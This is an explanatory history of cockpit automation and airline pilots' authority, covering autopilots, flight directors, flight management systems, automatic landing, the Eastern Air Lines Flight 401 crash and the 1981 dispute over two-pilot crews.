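# Cockpit automation and the changing authority of airline pilots, 1914 to 2026

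## How an airliner is flown and what can be handed to machines

Cockpit automation is the equipment that controls an airliner's path, engines and systems, or keeps the crew informed about them, without continuous work by the pilots. Inventors were building simple forms of it before the First World War, and nearly every transport aircraft has relied on it since shortly after the Second. Over a century, airline pilots went from flying the aircraft to supervising systems that fly it, and some of the skills and habits they would need to take over weakened. From 2010 on, regulators began to require or urge more hand-flying practice. This may mean that pilots have taken back some of the work once given to machines, or only that they now rehearse in a simulator what they still seldom do with passengers aboard. To judge which is true, we need to know fairly exactly what pilots can hand over to machines.

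### Three loops, one inside another

Much of flying consists of control loops, in which a pilot or a device compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, corrects the difference, and compares again. Billings (1991) divided the pilot's work into three such loops in a NASA report, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. The inner loop holds the aircraft's attitude, meaning its pitch (nose up or down), roll or bank (wings level or tilted) and yaw (nose left or right). The intermediate loop holds a path and a speed, such as due east at 10,000 feet and 250 knots. The outer loop follows a route from one airport to another.

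Each loop gets its target from the one outside it, whether the aircraft is flown by a machine or by a student pilot using eyes and hands. Suppose the route requires a heading of 090 degrees, due east, and the aircraft is pointing to 070. The intermediate loop turns that 20-degree error into a target bank, say 20 degrees to the right. The inner loop moves the ailerons, hinged surfaces on the wings, until the aircraft reaches that bank, and then keeps it there. As the nose comes round, the error and the target bank both shrink, and the wings are level again at about the moment the heading reaches 090.

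The loops differ mainly in how often they need attention. In rough air a pilot corrects attitude every second or so, while a route may need no change for half an hour. Billings expressed this as bandwidth, which falls from the inner loop to the outer one. He also pointed out that the system is never fully closed, because weather, air traffic controllers and the airline keep adding requirements from outside.

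An autopilot can take over the inner loop, moving the flight controls to hold or reach a chosen attitude, heading, altitude or path. The pilot switches it on, checks that the attitude stays reasonable, and remains ready to take back the controls. With the autopilot off, the pilot does this work, usually with some automatic help. Billings noted that yaw dampers, which counter the unwanted yaw of swept-wing jets in a turn, operate automatically in all jet aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's inputs and command the control surfaces electrically, even in manual flight.

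Two devices control an airliner's path and speed. The autopilot controls heading, altitude and rate of climb or descent, and the autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) sets engine thrust to hold a chosen speed or thrust. The pilot still selects the target values on a panel below the windscreen and checks that the aircraft reaches them. Speed depends on pitch as well as thrust, since an aircraft accelerates when its nose drops, so either device can control it. In a climb, the autothrottle commonly holds a fixed high thrust while the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep the speed. In level flight, the autopilot holds the altitude and the autothrottle holds the speed. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a circular advising manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, recommends that crews be unable to set both devices to control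 speed at once.

The flight management system (FMS) handles the outer loop. This computer stores the route, calculates speeds and the vertical profile from data such as weight and wind, and directs the autopilot and autothrottle to follow them. It does not move the control surfaces itself. The FAA likewise assigns planning the flight and generating the path to the FMS, and carrying out the resulting commands to the autopilot and autothrottle. The pilots type in the route, check it, and change it when the plan changes.

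### Flight directors and modes

The flight director is a halfway arrangement between flying by hand and flying on autopilot. A computer works out the pitch and bank that would bring the aircraft onto its path and displays guidance bars on the main display. The pilot moves the controls until the aircraft matches the bars, or uses them to check the autopilot when it is on. *Automatic Flight Control System* (2003), part of the crew manual for a CRJ regional jet, lists both uses. Billings credited flight directors with letting pilots of average ability fly very precise manoeuvres, but he also recorded the worry that crews would lose track of the plain instrument readings underneath. In one accident, a Delta Air Lines DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. Its crew had probably followed a flight director set to hold an attitude instead of to fly the approach,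 without cross-checking enough against the radio beams that mark the way down.

Whether pilots use the flight director matters when judging how much they still fly by hand. A pilot who follows its bars closes only the inner loop, because a computer has already solved the intermediate one. In raw data flying, which means flying manually from basic instruments without the flight director, the pilot closes both. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, broadly defines manual flight operations as those in which the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw "and/or thrust". That definition covers both a pilot with the bars in view and the autothrottle on and a pilot with neither, although they are practising rather different skills.

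A mode is a state of the autopilot or autothrottle that determines what it does, such as hold an altitude or a rate of descent. Modes can be active or armed. A pilot arms a mode by requesting it before the conditions for it exist, and the system switches to it automatically once they do. The system can also change modes without a request. In what the FAA calls a mode reversion, it returns to an earlier or default mode, for example because it cannot carry out the selected one. The FAA warns that crews may not expect this.

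Pilots learn which modes are active from the flight mode annunciator, a group of short labels usually on or near the main flight display. Colours distinguish armed modes from active ones. In the non-airliner equipment described on Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* page, armed modes are white, active modes are green, and a newly active mode appears in reversed colours for ten seconds. American design law requires such an indication in airliners and rules out relying on the position of the selector switch, because the switch shows what the pilot selected and the system may have changed mode since. A pilot's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what it will do next is called mode confusion.

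### One flight

On a flight with a captain and a first officer, either can be the pilot flying, and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the flight path. The pilot monitoring checks the path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations, and intervenes if necessary. They can exchange roles in flight. According to the FAA circular, the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off, and both pilots should be fully capable of flying it manually.

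Airlines and aircraft types differ in the details, but the loops might change hands like this:

| Stage | Attitude | Path and speed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and first climb | First officer, by hand | Flight director computes pitch and bank; autothrottle sets thrust | FMS |
| Climb | Autopilot | Autopilot holds speed with pitch; autothrottle holds climb thrust | FMS |
| Turn ordered by a controller | Autopilot | Autopilot, to a heading the first officer dials in | Controller and crew |
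| Cruise | Autopilot | Autopilot holds altitude; autothrottle holds speed | FMS |
| Descent | Autopilot | Autopilot and autothrottle | FMS, until a controller changes the plan |
| Approach | Autopilot | Autopilot follows the runway's radio beams; autothrottle holds speed | Crew select and arm the approach |
| Landing | First officer, by hand | First officer, by eye | Crew, with the runway in sight |

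Before departure the pilots load the route into the FMS. An error in these entries can go unnoticed for an hour and then lead the FMS to steer the aircraft accurately to the wrong place. To catch such errors, a regional safety advisory from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, described a routine in which the pilot flying confirms entries with the other pilot before activating them. ICAO (2022) also listed turning all automation off as one possible remedy when the aircraft is not doing what the crew want.

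The first officer flies the take-off by hand and engages the autopilot once above the minimum height approved for the aircraft. Soon afterwards a controller orders a turn to avoid other traffic. When the first officer dials a heading, the FMS stops steering, although the autopilot is still flying and the aircraft feels the same. The captain checks the number and the mode because, as the FAA notes, crews have mistaken the speed knob for the heading knob.

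In cruise, devices close all three loops, while the pilots monitor fuel, weather and progress and talk on the radio. The descent is busier, because controllers may change the runway or arrival route at short notice and the crew must decide whether to reprogram the FMS. *Cockpit Automation*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, recommends switching to simpler modes at such moments, such as a dialled heading, to give the crew time to enter the changes. Billings had earlier reported observations that automation may reduce workload in cruise, when it is low, and increase it during climbs and descents near airports, when it is high. He left open whether the cause was automation itself or only badly designed controls.

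For the approach, the first officer arms a mode that captures two radio beams from the runway, one for left-right alignment and the other for the descent path. The autopilot starts following each beam when the aircraft reaches it. On a clear day, the first officer then disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and lands by hand. On a two-hour flight, this pilot will have flown manually for a few minutes at each end. The first officer could also have flown the whole climb by hand, or the approach on raw data, if the airline's policy and the traffic allowed it.

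### What pilot authority consists of

Pilot authority combines legal responsibility for the flight with the practical power to direct the aircraft and overrule its systems. That power depends on both what the aircraft permits and what the pilot is able and ready to do. Legal responsibility, what the aircraft permits, and the pilot's readiness can each change independently.

Under the American rule, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", but must afterwards send a written report if the regulator asks for one. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) makes the pilot in command responsible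 for following its rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". A separate rule for American airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), adds responsibility for the safety of passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft, and full authority over the other crew members. On the example flight, the captain is pilot in command and therefore answers for the first officer's landing and for whatever the autopilot did before it.

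Technical power comes from the aircraft's design. The *Flight guidance system* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to give each pilot a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, using a button on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the autothrottle, using a control on the thrust levers. When the autopilot disconnects, a warning must alert both pilots by sight and sound. Pilots must also be able to push against an engaged system without creating a hazard. The FAA advises that the autopilot should disconnect when a pilot applies enough force to show intent, but not when someone bumps the controls while climbing into the seat. It gives 25 pounds at the control column or wheel as a figure that has worked on some aircraft types in phases of flight other than the approach.

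These provisions cover the autopilot and autothrottle, but they do not give the pilot a button to disconnect every computer between the cockpit controls and the control surfaces. On some fly-by-wire aircraft, envelope protection, software that resists or prevents commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft, stays active after the autopilot is disconnected. A manufacturer can therefore limit what a pilot is physically able to command without changing the pilot's legal responsibility.

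Skill and readiness are harder to see, because neither statutes nor wiring diagrams record them. According to SKYbrary, pilots who always fly with the autothrottle on can quickly lose the habit of scanning the speed, and may then miss even a large deviation after it disconnects. SKYbrary also describes automation dependency, in which pilots feel fully confident of controlling the aircraft only when all its systems are working. These pilots are reluctant to switch anything off, and when a system fails they tend to keep relying on whatever automation is left. Airline policy can add to the problem. If a company forbids manual flying with the autothrottle disconnected, its pilots get less practice at controlling thrust by hand, even though the captain's legal authority is unchanged and the disconnect button still works.

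Billings argued that designers must give pilots practical power to match their responsibility. In his view, a pilot who bears ultimate responsibility must be in command, and to command, the pilot must be involved in the operation. That requires the pilot to be informed and able to monitor the automatic systems, which must therefore behave predictably. His argument is about how cockpits should be, and the law's wording does not guarantee that the pilot who answers for a flight has been kept involved in it.

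Pilots' readiness can decline for years without an accident to reveal it. This may be an example of "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that engineers and managers at NASA came to regard damage to the seals of the shuttle's boosters as normal, and that each safe return strengthened this belief. It is unclear whether the term fits the cockpit, because pilots who rarely fly by hand are often following company procedures, which SKYbrary describes as oriented towards maximum use of automation, and it is not obvious what standard they depart from. But the people Vaughan studied were also convinced that they had followed all the rules, even though the performance they were willing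 to accept had shifted.

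## 1914 to the 1970s: from holding a heading to landing in fog

The first well-known machine to control an aircraft's attitude automatically was a gyroscopic stabiliser developed by the American inventor Lawrence Sperry. On 18 June 1914, at an aircraft safety competition on the Seine near Paris, Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat past the judges with both arms in the air. On the next pass, his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about seven feet out along a wing. On the last pass, according to HistoryNet, both men stood on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty. Sperry won 50,000 francs.

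The device weighed 40 pounds and had four gyroscopes turning at 7,000 revolutions a minute. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between them measures the aircraft's error. As that angle grew, a linkage moved valves that let compressed air into pistons, which moved the control surfaces by an amount that depended on the angle. *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), a presidential address published by the Royal Institute of Navigation, adds that spectators could see the ailerons move to offset Cachin's weight. If the aircraft came close to stalling, the stabiliser could also put it into a dive to regain speed. HistoryNet also reports an unassisted take-off and landing, which is hard to believe because nothing in its description of the device measured height.

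If the controls correct only in proportion to the error, the aircraft overshoots, because its inertia keeps it rolling after its wings come level. Ship designers had met the same problem when they tried to steer from a gyrocompass, and in 1913 James Henderson solved it by adding a gyroscope that measured the rate of turn. This measurement provides damping. The faster the craft is already returning, the smaller the correction, until the controls begin to slow the return.

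This example uses illustrative figures, not Sperry's, and ignores air resistance. A gust tips an aircraft 10 degrees to the right. A wing-leveller applies half a degree of aileron for each degree of bank, and subtracts one degree for each degree per second at which the aircraft is already rolling back towards level. Each degree of aileron changes the roll rate by one degree per second every second.

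| Time | Bank | Rolling back at | Aileron for the bank | Taken off as damping | Net aileron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0° | 0.0°/s | 5.0° | 0.0° | 5.0° |
| 1 s | 8.2° | 2.9°/s | 4.1° | 2.9° | 1.2° |
| 2 s | 5.1° | 3.1°/s | 2.5° | 3.1° | −0.6° |
| 3 s | 2.4° | 2.2°/s | 1.2° | 2.2° | −1.0° |
| 4 s | 0.7° | 1.2°/s | 0.3° | 1.2° | −0.9° |

From second 2 on, the ailerons slow the roll. The wings pass level shortly before second 5, overshoot by less than half a degree, and settle. Without damping, the aircraft would reach level after 2.2 seconds while still rolling at 7 degrees per second, then swing 10 degrees to the left and keep swinging.

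William Cathcart, an aviation writer quoted in Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind*, said after the Paris flight that the human factor could now be "entirely eliminated". Sperry's earlier trials had given reason to doubt this. The US Navy had assigned Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger to observe them, and he tended to grab the controls whenever the stabiliser seemed slow. On one flight he resisted the urge for too long and the aircraft flew into the water, though both men survived. The French tested the stabiliser during the First World War and found that it was too heavy and hindered the sudden manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat.

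The autopilot was better suited to long flights. Time's *Aeronautics Gyroscopic Stabilizer* describes a later Sperry model that kept a Ford airliner level and on course through wind and fog, while the pilot hardly touched the controls except at take-off and landing. In July 1933 Wiley Post fell asleep over the Canadian Rockies while flying alone around the world, and his Sperry autopilot kept the aircraft straight and level. Billings quotes a New York Times prediction that commercial flying would become automatic.

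### Radio beams and an Atlantic crossing

An aircraft whose autopilot holds a heading can still drift off its route. A 20-knot crosswind carries it about 20 nautical miles sideways in an hour without turning the nose, and a gyroscope does not detect the drift. Someone has to work out the wind and choose a new heading.

After the Second World War, engineers connected autopilots to radio receivers so that they could follow lines set by transmitters on the ground. ICAO's *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992) describes connections to two kinds of transmitter, the VOR, a beacon that marks out bearings, and the instrument landing system, whose two beams lead down to a runway. The autopilot now corrected the aircraft's displacement from the line. If the wind pushed the aircraft to the left of a beam, the autopilot turned it slightly to the right until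 it was back in the centre. Earlier autopilots had reduced pilots' fatigue, and this one also made flying more precise. ICAO describes it as the state of the art when jet airliners entered service in the late 1950s.

By then a US Air Force C-54 transport had crossed the Atlantic under automatic control. It took off automatically from Stephenville, Newfoundland, on 21 September 1947 and landed at Brize Norton, England, 12 hours and 5 minutes later. Neither the pilot nor the navigator interfered with the equipment, according to *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948). The equipment included three heading selectors, two units that logged distance flown through the air, and a radio compass that switched itself among preselected stations. Colonel Gillespie said in British Movietone News' *Plane Without Pilot Flies Atlantic* (1947) that the crew had pressed a single button.

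The flight proved that a machine could carry out a whole plan, at least in good weather. Time's *No Hands* describes the day at Brize Norton as unusually fine. The flight was much weaker evidence that a machine could handle a change of plan, because the selectors held what people had set before departure. An airline crew would still have had to deal with a storm on the route or a new instruction from a controller.

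Jets gave pilots more automatic help while they flew by hand. Besides the yaw damper, there was the Mach trimmer, which counters an airliner's tendency to drop its nose near the speed of sound.

### How radio operators and navigators left

Early airliners needed a flight-deck crew of five, according to Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, writing in Aerospace America. The crew consisted of two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Radio operators were the first to go, because better radios let pilots talk to the ground themselves. Navigators followed when equipment began to give a continuous position. Billings lists three kinds: Doppler radar, which senses the aircraft's movement over the ground; inertial navigation, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers; and LORAN, which fixes a position from low-frequency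 ground stations.

Neither job disappeared completely. Pilots took over the talking, and they now had to enter positions into the navigation equipment and notice when its answers were wrong. Their practical control of the route grew, since they no longer depended on a specialist for it, but there was also one person fewer to catch a mistake. (The flight engineer stayed until airlines adopted two-pilot jets in the 1980s.)

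### Landing in fog

By the 1960s the autopilot could follow radio beams down to a few hundred feet above the ground, where the pilot took over and landed by sight. If fog hid the runway, the flight had to wait or divert. To prevent these delays, the autopilot also had to fly the last half-minute to touchdown.

Automatic landing depended partly on the autothrottle, which applies the same feedback to speed. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, indicated when to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown. According to ICAO, solid-state electronics made it possible to integrate the autothrottle with the autopilot and to land automatically. On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident flying from Paris to London Heathrow made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. Approval to land passengers this way in dense fog came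 later.

Automatic landing in fog was delayed mainly by concern about failures. An airliner on approach descends at roughly 12 feet per second, so a fault at 100 feet leaves about eight seconds before touchdown. On a clear day the pilot can take over and land by eye, but in fog a pilot who takes over cannot see the runway and may be less able to land safely than the autopilot was.

With a single autopilot channel, a faulty signal could push the nose down before anyone understood why. A system with two channels can compare them. If they disagree, it cannot identify the faulty one, so it disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim, without a lurch. This design, called fail-passive, is safe as long as the pilot can see to land or has the height to climb away. A system with three channels can disconnect one that disagrees with the other two and complete the landing, which makes it fail-operational.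 The Trident had three channels. The Lockheed L-1011, which entered service in 1972, had two autopilots, each with paired channels that monitored themselves, and the crew could engage both autopilots together only for an automatic landing.

Regulators also changed what they required of pilots. Crews reported difficulty learning the more complex parts of the new systems, so pilots now had to demonstrate proficiency in using them to gain their certificates. ICAO notes that earlier requirements had emphasised the ability to operate without such aids. The change was reasonable, and it moved training in the opposite direction from the rules of the 2010s.

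### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that had been in service for four months was approaching Miami from New York with 176 people aboard. The green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

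The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer (the flight engineer) below the cockpit to look at the nose gear through a sight. About then, 288 seconds before the crash, the aircraft lurched slightly downward and began to sink. It lost 100 feet before a nose-up correction stopped the descent.

The altitude-hold mode had probably just disengaged. On this aircraft, a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control column, depending on which autopilot was in use, cancelled altitude hold. The autopilot then reverted to control wheel steering, a basic mode that held the aircraft's attitude and let a pilot change it with light pressure. The engagement lever did not move and no disconnect warning appeared. Normally, the only signs were that a light went out on the panel below the windscreen and the letters "ALT" vanished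 from the mode displays. The NTSB thought it conceivable that the captain had leaned on the column while turning to speak to the second officer. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* calls this an inadvertent autopilot disconnection, but the NTSB found that the autopilot was still working, in a mode the crew did not know was active.

About two minutes later someone began reducing thrust. The NTSB believed that a pilot did so deliberately because the speed was too high, and that he trusted the autopilot to keep the altitude. Altitude hold would have raised the nose to compensate, but the autopilot was in control wheel steering, so the aircraft descended.

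A half-second chime sounded at 1,750 feet, and nobody mentioned it. An amber light should also have flashed, but according to the FAA it did not operate below 2,500 feet on Eastern's aircraft. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on radar, knew that such readings were sometimes false, and asked only how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back to the airport, and twenty-one seconds later the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds after that, the aircraft struck the Everglades in a left bank. Its nose gear was down, and both bulbs in the gear's indicator had burned out. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later.

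The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, and found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching the flight at all times. Its analysis also noted that Eastern's pilots had been taught about control wheel steering but had almost no experience of it, because the airline did not permit it and required them to use the autopilot's command modes. Pilots testified that crews depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected, particularly in cruise. The redundant equipment could keep working after a failure during an automatic landing, but it offered no such assurance in cruise, where crews trusted it most.

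According to the FAA, Flight 401 was among the accidents that led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains crews to divide tasks and speak up. The NTSB also pressed for ground proximity warning systems, which transport aircraft began to carry in 1975. Billings credits these systems with a sharp fall in crashes of airworthy aircraft into terrain. Both remedies addressed the failure to notice the descent, but neither gave pilots more time flying by hand.

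### The first questions about practice

There was already some evidence that automation relieved pilots. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes a 1962 simulator experiment by P. J. Ekstrom that compared basic stabilisation with a system that could also hold a chosen attitude or heading. Ekstrom measured how fast pilots reacted to a visual signal while flying, since a busier pilot should react more slowly. He tested only two pilots and found that more automation reduced their workload, which peaked at the transitions between phases of flight.

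In 1977, the researcher E. Edwards raised the question of how monitoring would affect pilots over a career in "Automation in civil transport aircraft", published in the journal Applied Ergonomics. Gawron quotes seven questions for designers from the paper. Edwards asked what happens to skill when pilots have "only occasional practice at manual control tasks", and whether they control the aircraft less well when an equipment failure suddenly requires them to take over. Edwards also asked whether limits on flying hours still made sense for a job that was mostly passive monitoring. A year earlier, Edwards had criticised the habit of automating whatever could be automated, whether or not it was desirable. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry took up the same concerns in 1980.

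Edwards raised these questions but offered no measurements to answer them. The question about skill was particularly about a generation of pilots without long experience of older equipment. Flight 401 provides little evidence about such pilots, because its captain had joined Eastern in 1940, held ratings on aircraft as old as the DC-3, and had flown 29,700 hours, only 280 of them in the L-1011.

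## 1978 to 1985: flight management computers, two-pilot crews and the first warnings

In July 1978, a year after Edwards asked what monitoring would do to pilots' skill, United Airlines placed the order that launched the Boeing 767. The 767 entered service in 1982, followed in 1983 by the narrower Boeing 757 and the Airbus A310. All three had a flight management system (FMS) and a cockpit designed for two pilots. Inertial navigation on older long-range jets could already steer the autopilot through a short list of positions, but the FMS covered the whole flight, including the climb, the descent and the choice of speed.

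### How a flight management system works

The FMS stores the positions of beacons, airways, runways and standard arrival routes in a database that the airline updates every 28 days. Before departure the pilots enter the route on a keyboard with a small screen. The computer looks up each point and builds a list of waypoints joined by legs.

To follow the legs, the computer needs a running estimate of the aircraft's position. Inertial navigation provides one by adding up every movement since the aircraft left the gate, but the error can grow by a mile or more in an hour. Over land, the computer corrects the estimate using radio measurements of the distance to ground stations. If one station is 40 miles away and another 60, the aircraft must be at one of the two points where circles with those radii around the stations cross, and the inertial estimate is easily accurate enough to identify the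 right one.

Lateral guidance compares this position with the current leg and has the autopilot correct any drift, much as earlier autopilots kept an aircraft on a radio beam. The FMS also starts each turn early so that the aircraft rolls out on the next leg instead of overshooting it.

Vertical guidance works backwards from the arrival. With its engines at idle, an airliner covers roughly three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet it descends. To descend from 37,000 feet to 10,000, it should therefore start down about 81 miles before the point where it must reach 10,000, plus a few miles for slowing down. The FMS refines this estimate using the aircraft's weight and the forecast wind. If a controller keeps the aircraft at cruising altitude ten miles too long, it will be more than 3,000 feet above the planned path, and the pilots will have to extend the speedbrakes or ask for a longer route.

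### Speed chosen by cost

An airline pays for a flight partly by the hour, in wages and maintenance, and partly by the gallon. Flying faster saves time, but above a certain speed it burns more fuel per mile. If T is the cost of an hour, P the price of a gallon, F the fuel flow in gallons per hour and V the speed over the ground, then

cost per mile = (T + P × F) / V.

Dividing this by P changes the units but not the speed at which the cost is lowest. That speed therefore depends on (T/P + F) / V, and the only economic figure required is the cost index, T/P, which is the cost of time divided by the cost of fuel. An index of zero gives the speed that burns the least fuel per mile, and a very high index gives the fastest speed the system allows.

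Jet fuel cost about 38 cents a gallon in 1978, and *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) cited a forecast of more than a dollar by the end of 1980. The example below uses those two prices for an invented aircraft that flies in still air and has time costs of $500 an hour.

| Speed (knots) | Fuel per nautical mile (gallons) | Time cost per mile | Total per mile, fuel at $0.38 | Total per mile, fuel at $1.00 |
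|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 3.20 | $1.136 | $2.352 | $4.336 |
| 450 | 3.21 | $1.111 | $2.331 | **$4.321** |
| 460 | 3.24 | $1.087 | $2.318 | $4.327 |
| 470 | 3.29 | $1.064 | **$2.314** | $4.354 |
| 480 | 3.36 | $1.042 | $2.318 | $4.402 |

When fuel rises from 38 cents to a dollar a gallon, the cost index falls from 1,316 gallons per hour to 500 (about 88 and 34 in Boeing's units, dollars per hour divided by cents per pound). The cheapest speed in the table falls from 470 knots to 450. Over 1,000 miles, the slower flight takes nearly six minutes longer and burns 80 gallons (2.4%) less fuel.

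Pilots could not find such a shallow minimum by feel, but finding it was worthwhile. Wiener and Curry cited an analysis of one major American airline that found a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. The airline normally supplies the index, so it took over part of a decision that captains used to make in the cockpit. The captain can still enter a different index or select a speed directly.

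### From steering to programming and checking

ICAO drew the links between the pilot and the aircraft as a chain that grew longer over time. In the earliest version, the pilot moved the controls, which moved the aircraft. In the latest, the pilot typed on a keyboard, and the flight management system (FMS), the autopilot and the control systems were between the keyboard and the aircraft.

As pilots did less steering and more typing, their mistakes changed. A pilot who steers badly is usually off by a little and sees it at once, but a typing error can be enormous and have no effect until later. ICAO compared this to a digital alarm clock, which people can set to the exact minute and still get wrong by twelve hours. Wiener and Curry described a crew who entered their starting position as a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the inertial system detected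 the error before take-off, and the aircraft had to go back because the system couldn't be reset in flight.

Programming the computer also took pilots' attention away from the flight. One crew, told to enter a holding pattern, flew past its starting point while they were still finding it on the chart and typing it in. Another crew, cleared to a point given as a latitude and longitude, struggled to find the format the computer would accept. Either crew could have dialled in a heading in seconds, though that would not have programmed the hold or the new route.

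The new cockpits had a map display that made some route errors easier to spot. It drew the programmed route ahead of the aircraft, so a badly misplaced waypoint appeared as an odd bend in the line. Pilots could also compare the course and length of each leg with the printed flight plan. But both checks helped only if someone made them before the aircraft reached the error.

### The dispute over the third seat

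The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at a panel for the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and air systems. Boeing had to simplify or automate those systems to do without a flight engineer. ICAO lists some of the accidents that a Boeing design committee reviewed, with the remedy for each. Crews had forgotten to heat the probes that measure airspeed, so Boeing made the heat come on when the engines started. Crews had mismanaged fuel, so the new aircraft managed it automatically and warned of shortages and imbalance. A flight engineer had switched off the ground proximity warning, so Boeing put the switch where both pilots could see it.

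The dispute reached a crisis over a less advanced aircraft, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, a stretched version of an existing twin-engined jet. In August 1980 the FAA approved it for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected strongly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 and led to a presidential task force. President Reagan gave the task force 120 days. Its members were John McLucas, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force.

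*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out the arguments for and against a third crew member. Supporters of three-person crews argued that the third person gave an extra margin of safety when several things went wrong together, when a pilot fell ill, or when someone needed to look out for other traffic. Most did not call two-person aircraft unsafe. They thought automatic systems were less reliable than the manufacturers claimed and often added work. They also objected that the FAA had left mental workload out of its assessment and had tested the aircraft without ordinary airline pilots. ALPA conceded that a third person might one day be unnecessary.

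The manufacturers, the airlines and many other pilots replied that jets with two-person crews had flown since the mid-1960s with a good record, and by 1980 made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures. They argued that a third person with little to do would become bored, might distract the others, and could see little traffic from the engineer's seat. They also said that if calls from the cabin or the company overloaded a crew, the remedy was to stop the calls. Pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

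The task force reviewed the studies from both sides and then analysed 230 accidents involving American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971 to 1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
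| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. For crew-related accidents, which crew size appears safer depends on whether the rate is calculated per departure or per hour. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports. It also reviewed the investigators' files on the 74 crew-related accidents and found that no investigator had considered crew size.

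Some evidence favoured the unions. In NASA's voluntary incident reports, two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude at a higher rate than three-person crews. In 37% of the reported near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first. The task force declined to rely on these reports because nobody had verified them and its staff often had to guess crew size from the narrative.

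McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and "potentially" the 757, 767 and A310 as well. They found that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety" on any of them. They called the safety records of two-person and three-person aircraft statistically indistinguishable, and inferred that two-person aircraft were at least as safe. That inference goes a little too far, because failing to find a difference among 74 accidents does not rule one out. The records also came from older jets. For the DC-9-80, Douglas had measured workload by listing the crew's visible tasks along a timeline, and it admitted that this left out mental work, which the new systems were likely to increase.

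The safety record has mostly supported the decision. Billings noted that after ten years of highly automated two-person aircraft, American accident rates had stayed level or fallen. The pilots gained direct control but lost a colleague who could check their work, as they had when the navigators left. ALPA has since defended the two-pilot crew against proposals for a single pilot, as in *Aviation's Safeguard*.

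### Had automation passed its best point?

Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, stayed out of the argument over crew size and asked more broadly which cockpit functions designers *should* automate, now that microprocessors had made it possible to automate almost any of them. They saw some reason to think that cockpit automation had already passed "the point of optimality".

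They distinguished automating control, as an autopilot does while the pilot monitors it, from automating monitoring, as a ground proximity warning does while the pilot stays in control. Either can increase without the other, so a pilot can fly by hand with a full set of warnings or let an autopilot fly with hardly any. In their scheme, too little automation of control causes high workload and fatigue, while too much causes boredom, complacency and "erosion of competence".

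This makes them less hostile to machines than the question about optimality suggests. They thought well of the ground proximity warning, despite its false alarms. But the number of warnings had also grown, from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the 747, and a single fault could set off several at once.

Their most striking case was a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. It had a device that sensed when an engine lost power and feathered its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the wind, so that a hurried crew would not shut down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of the healthy right engine. This led the crew to make the error the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the aircraft crashed into the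 sea.

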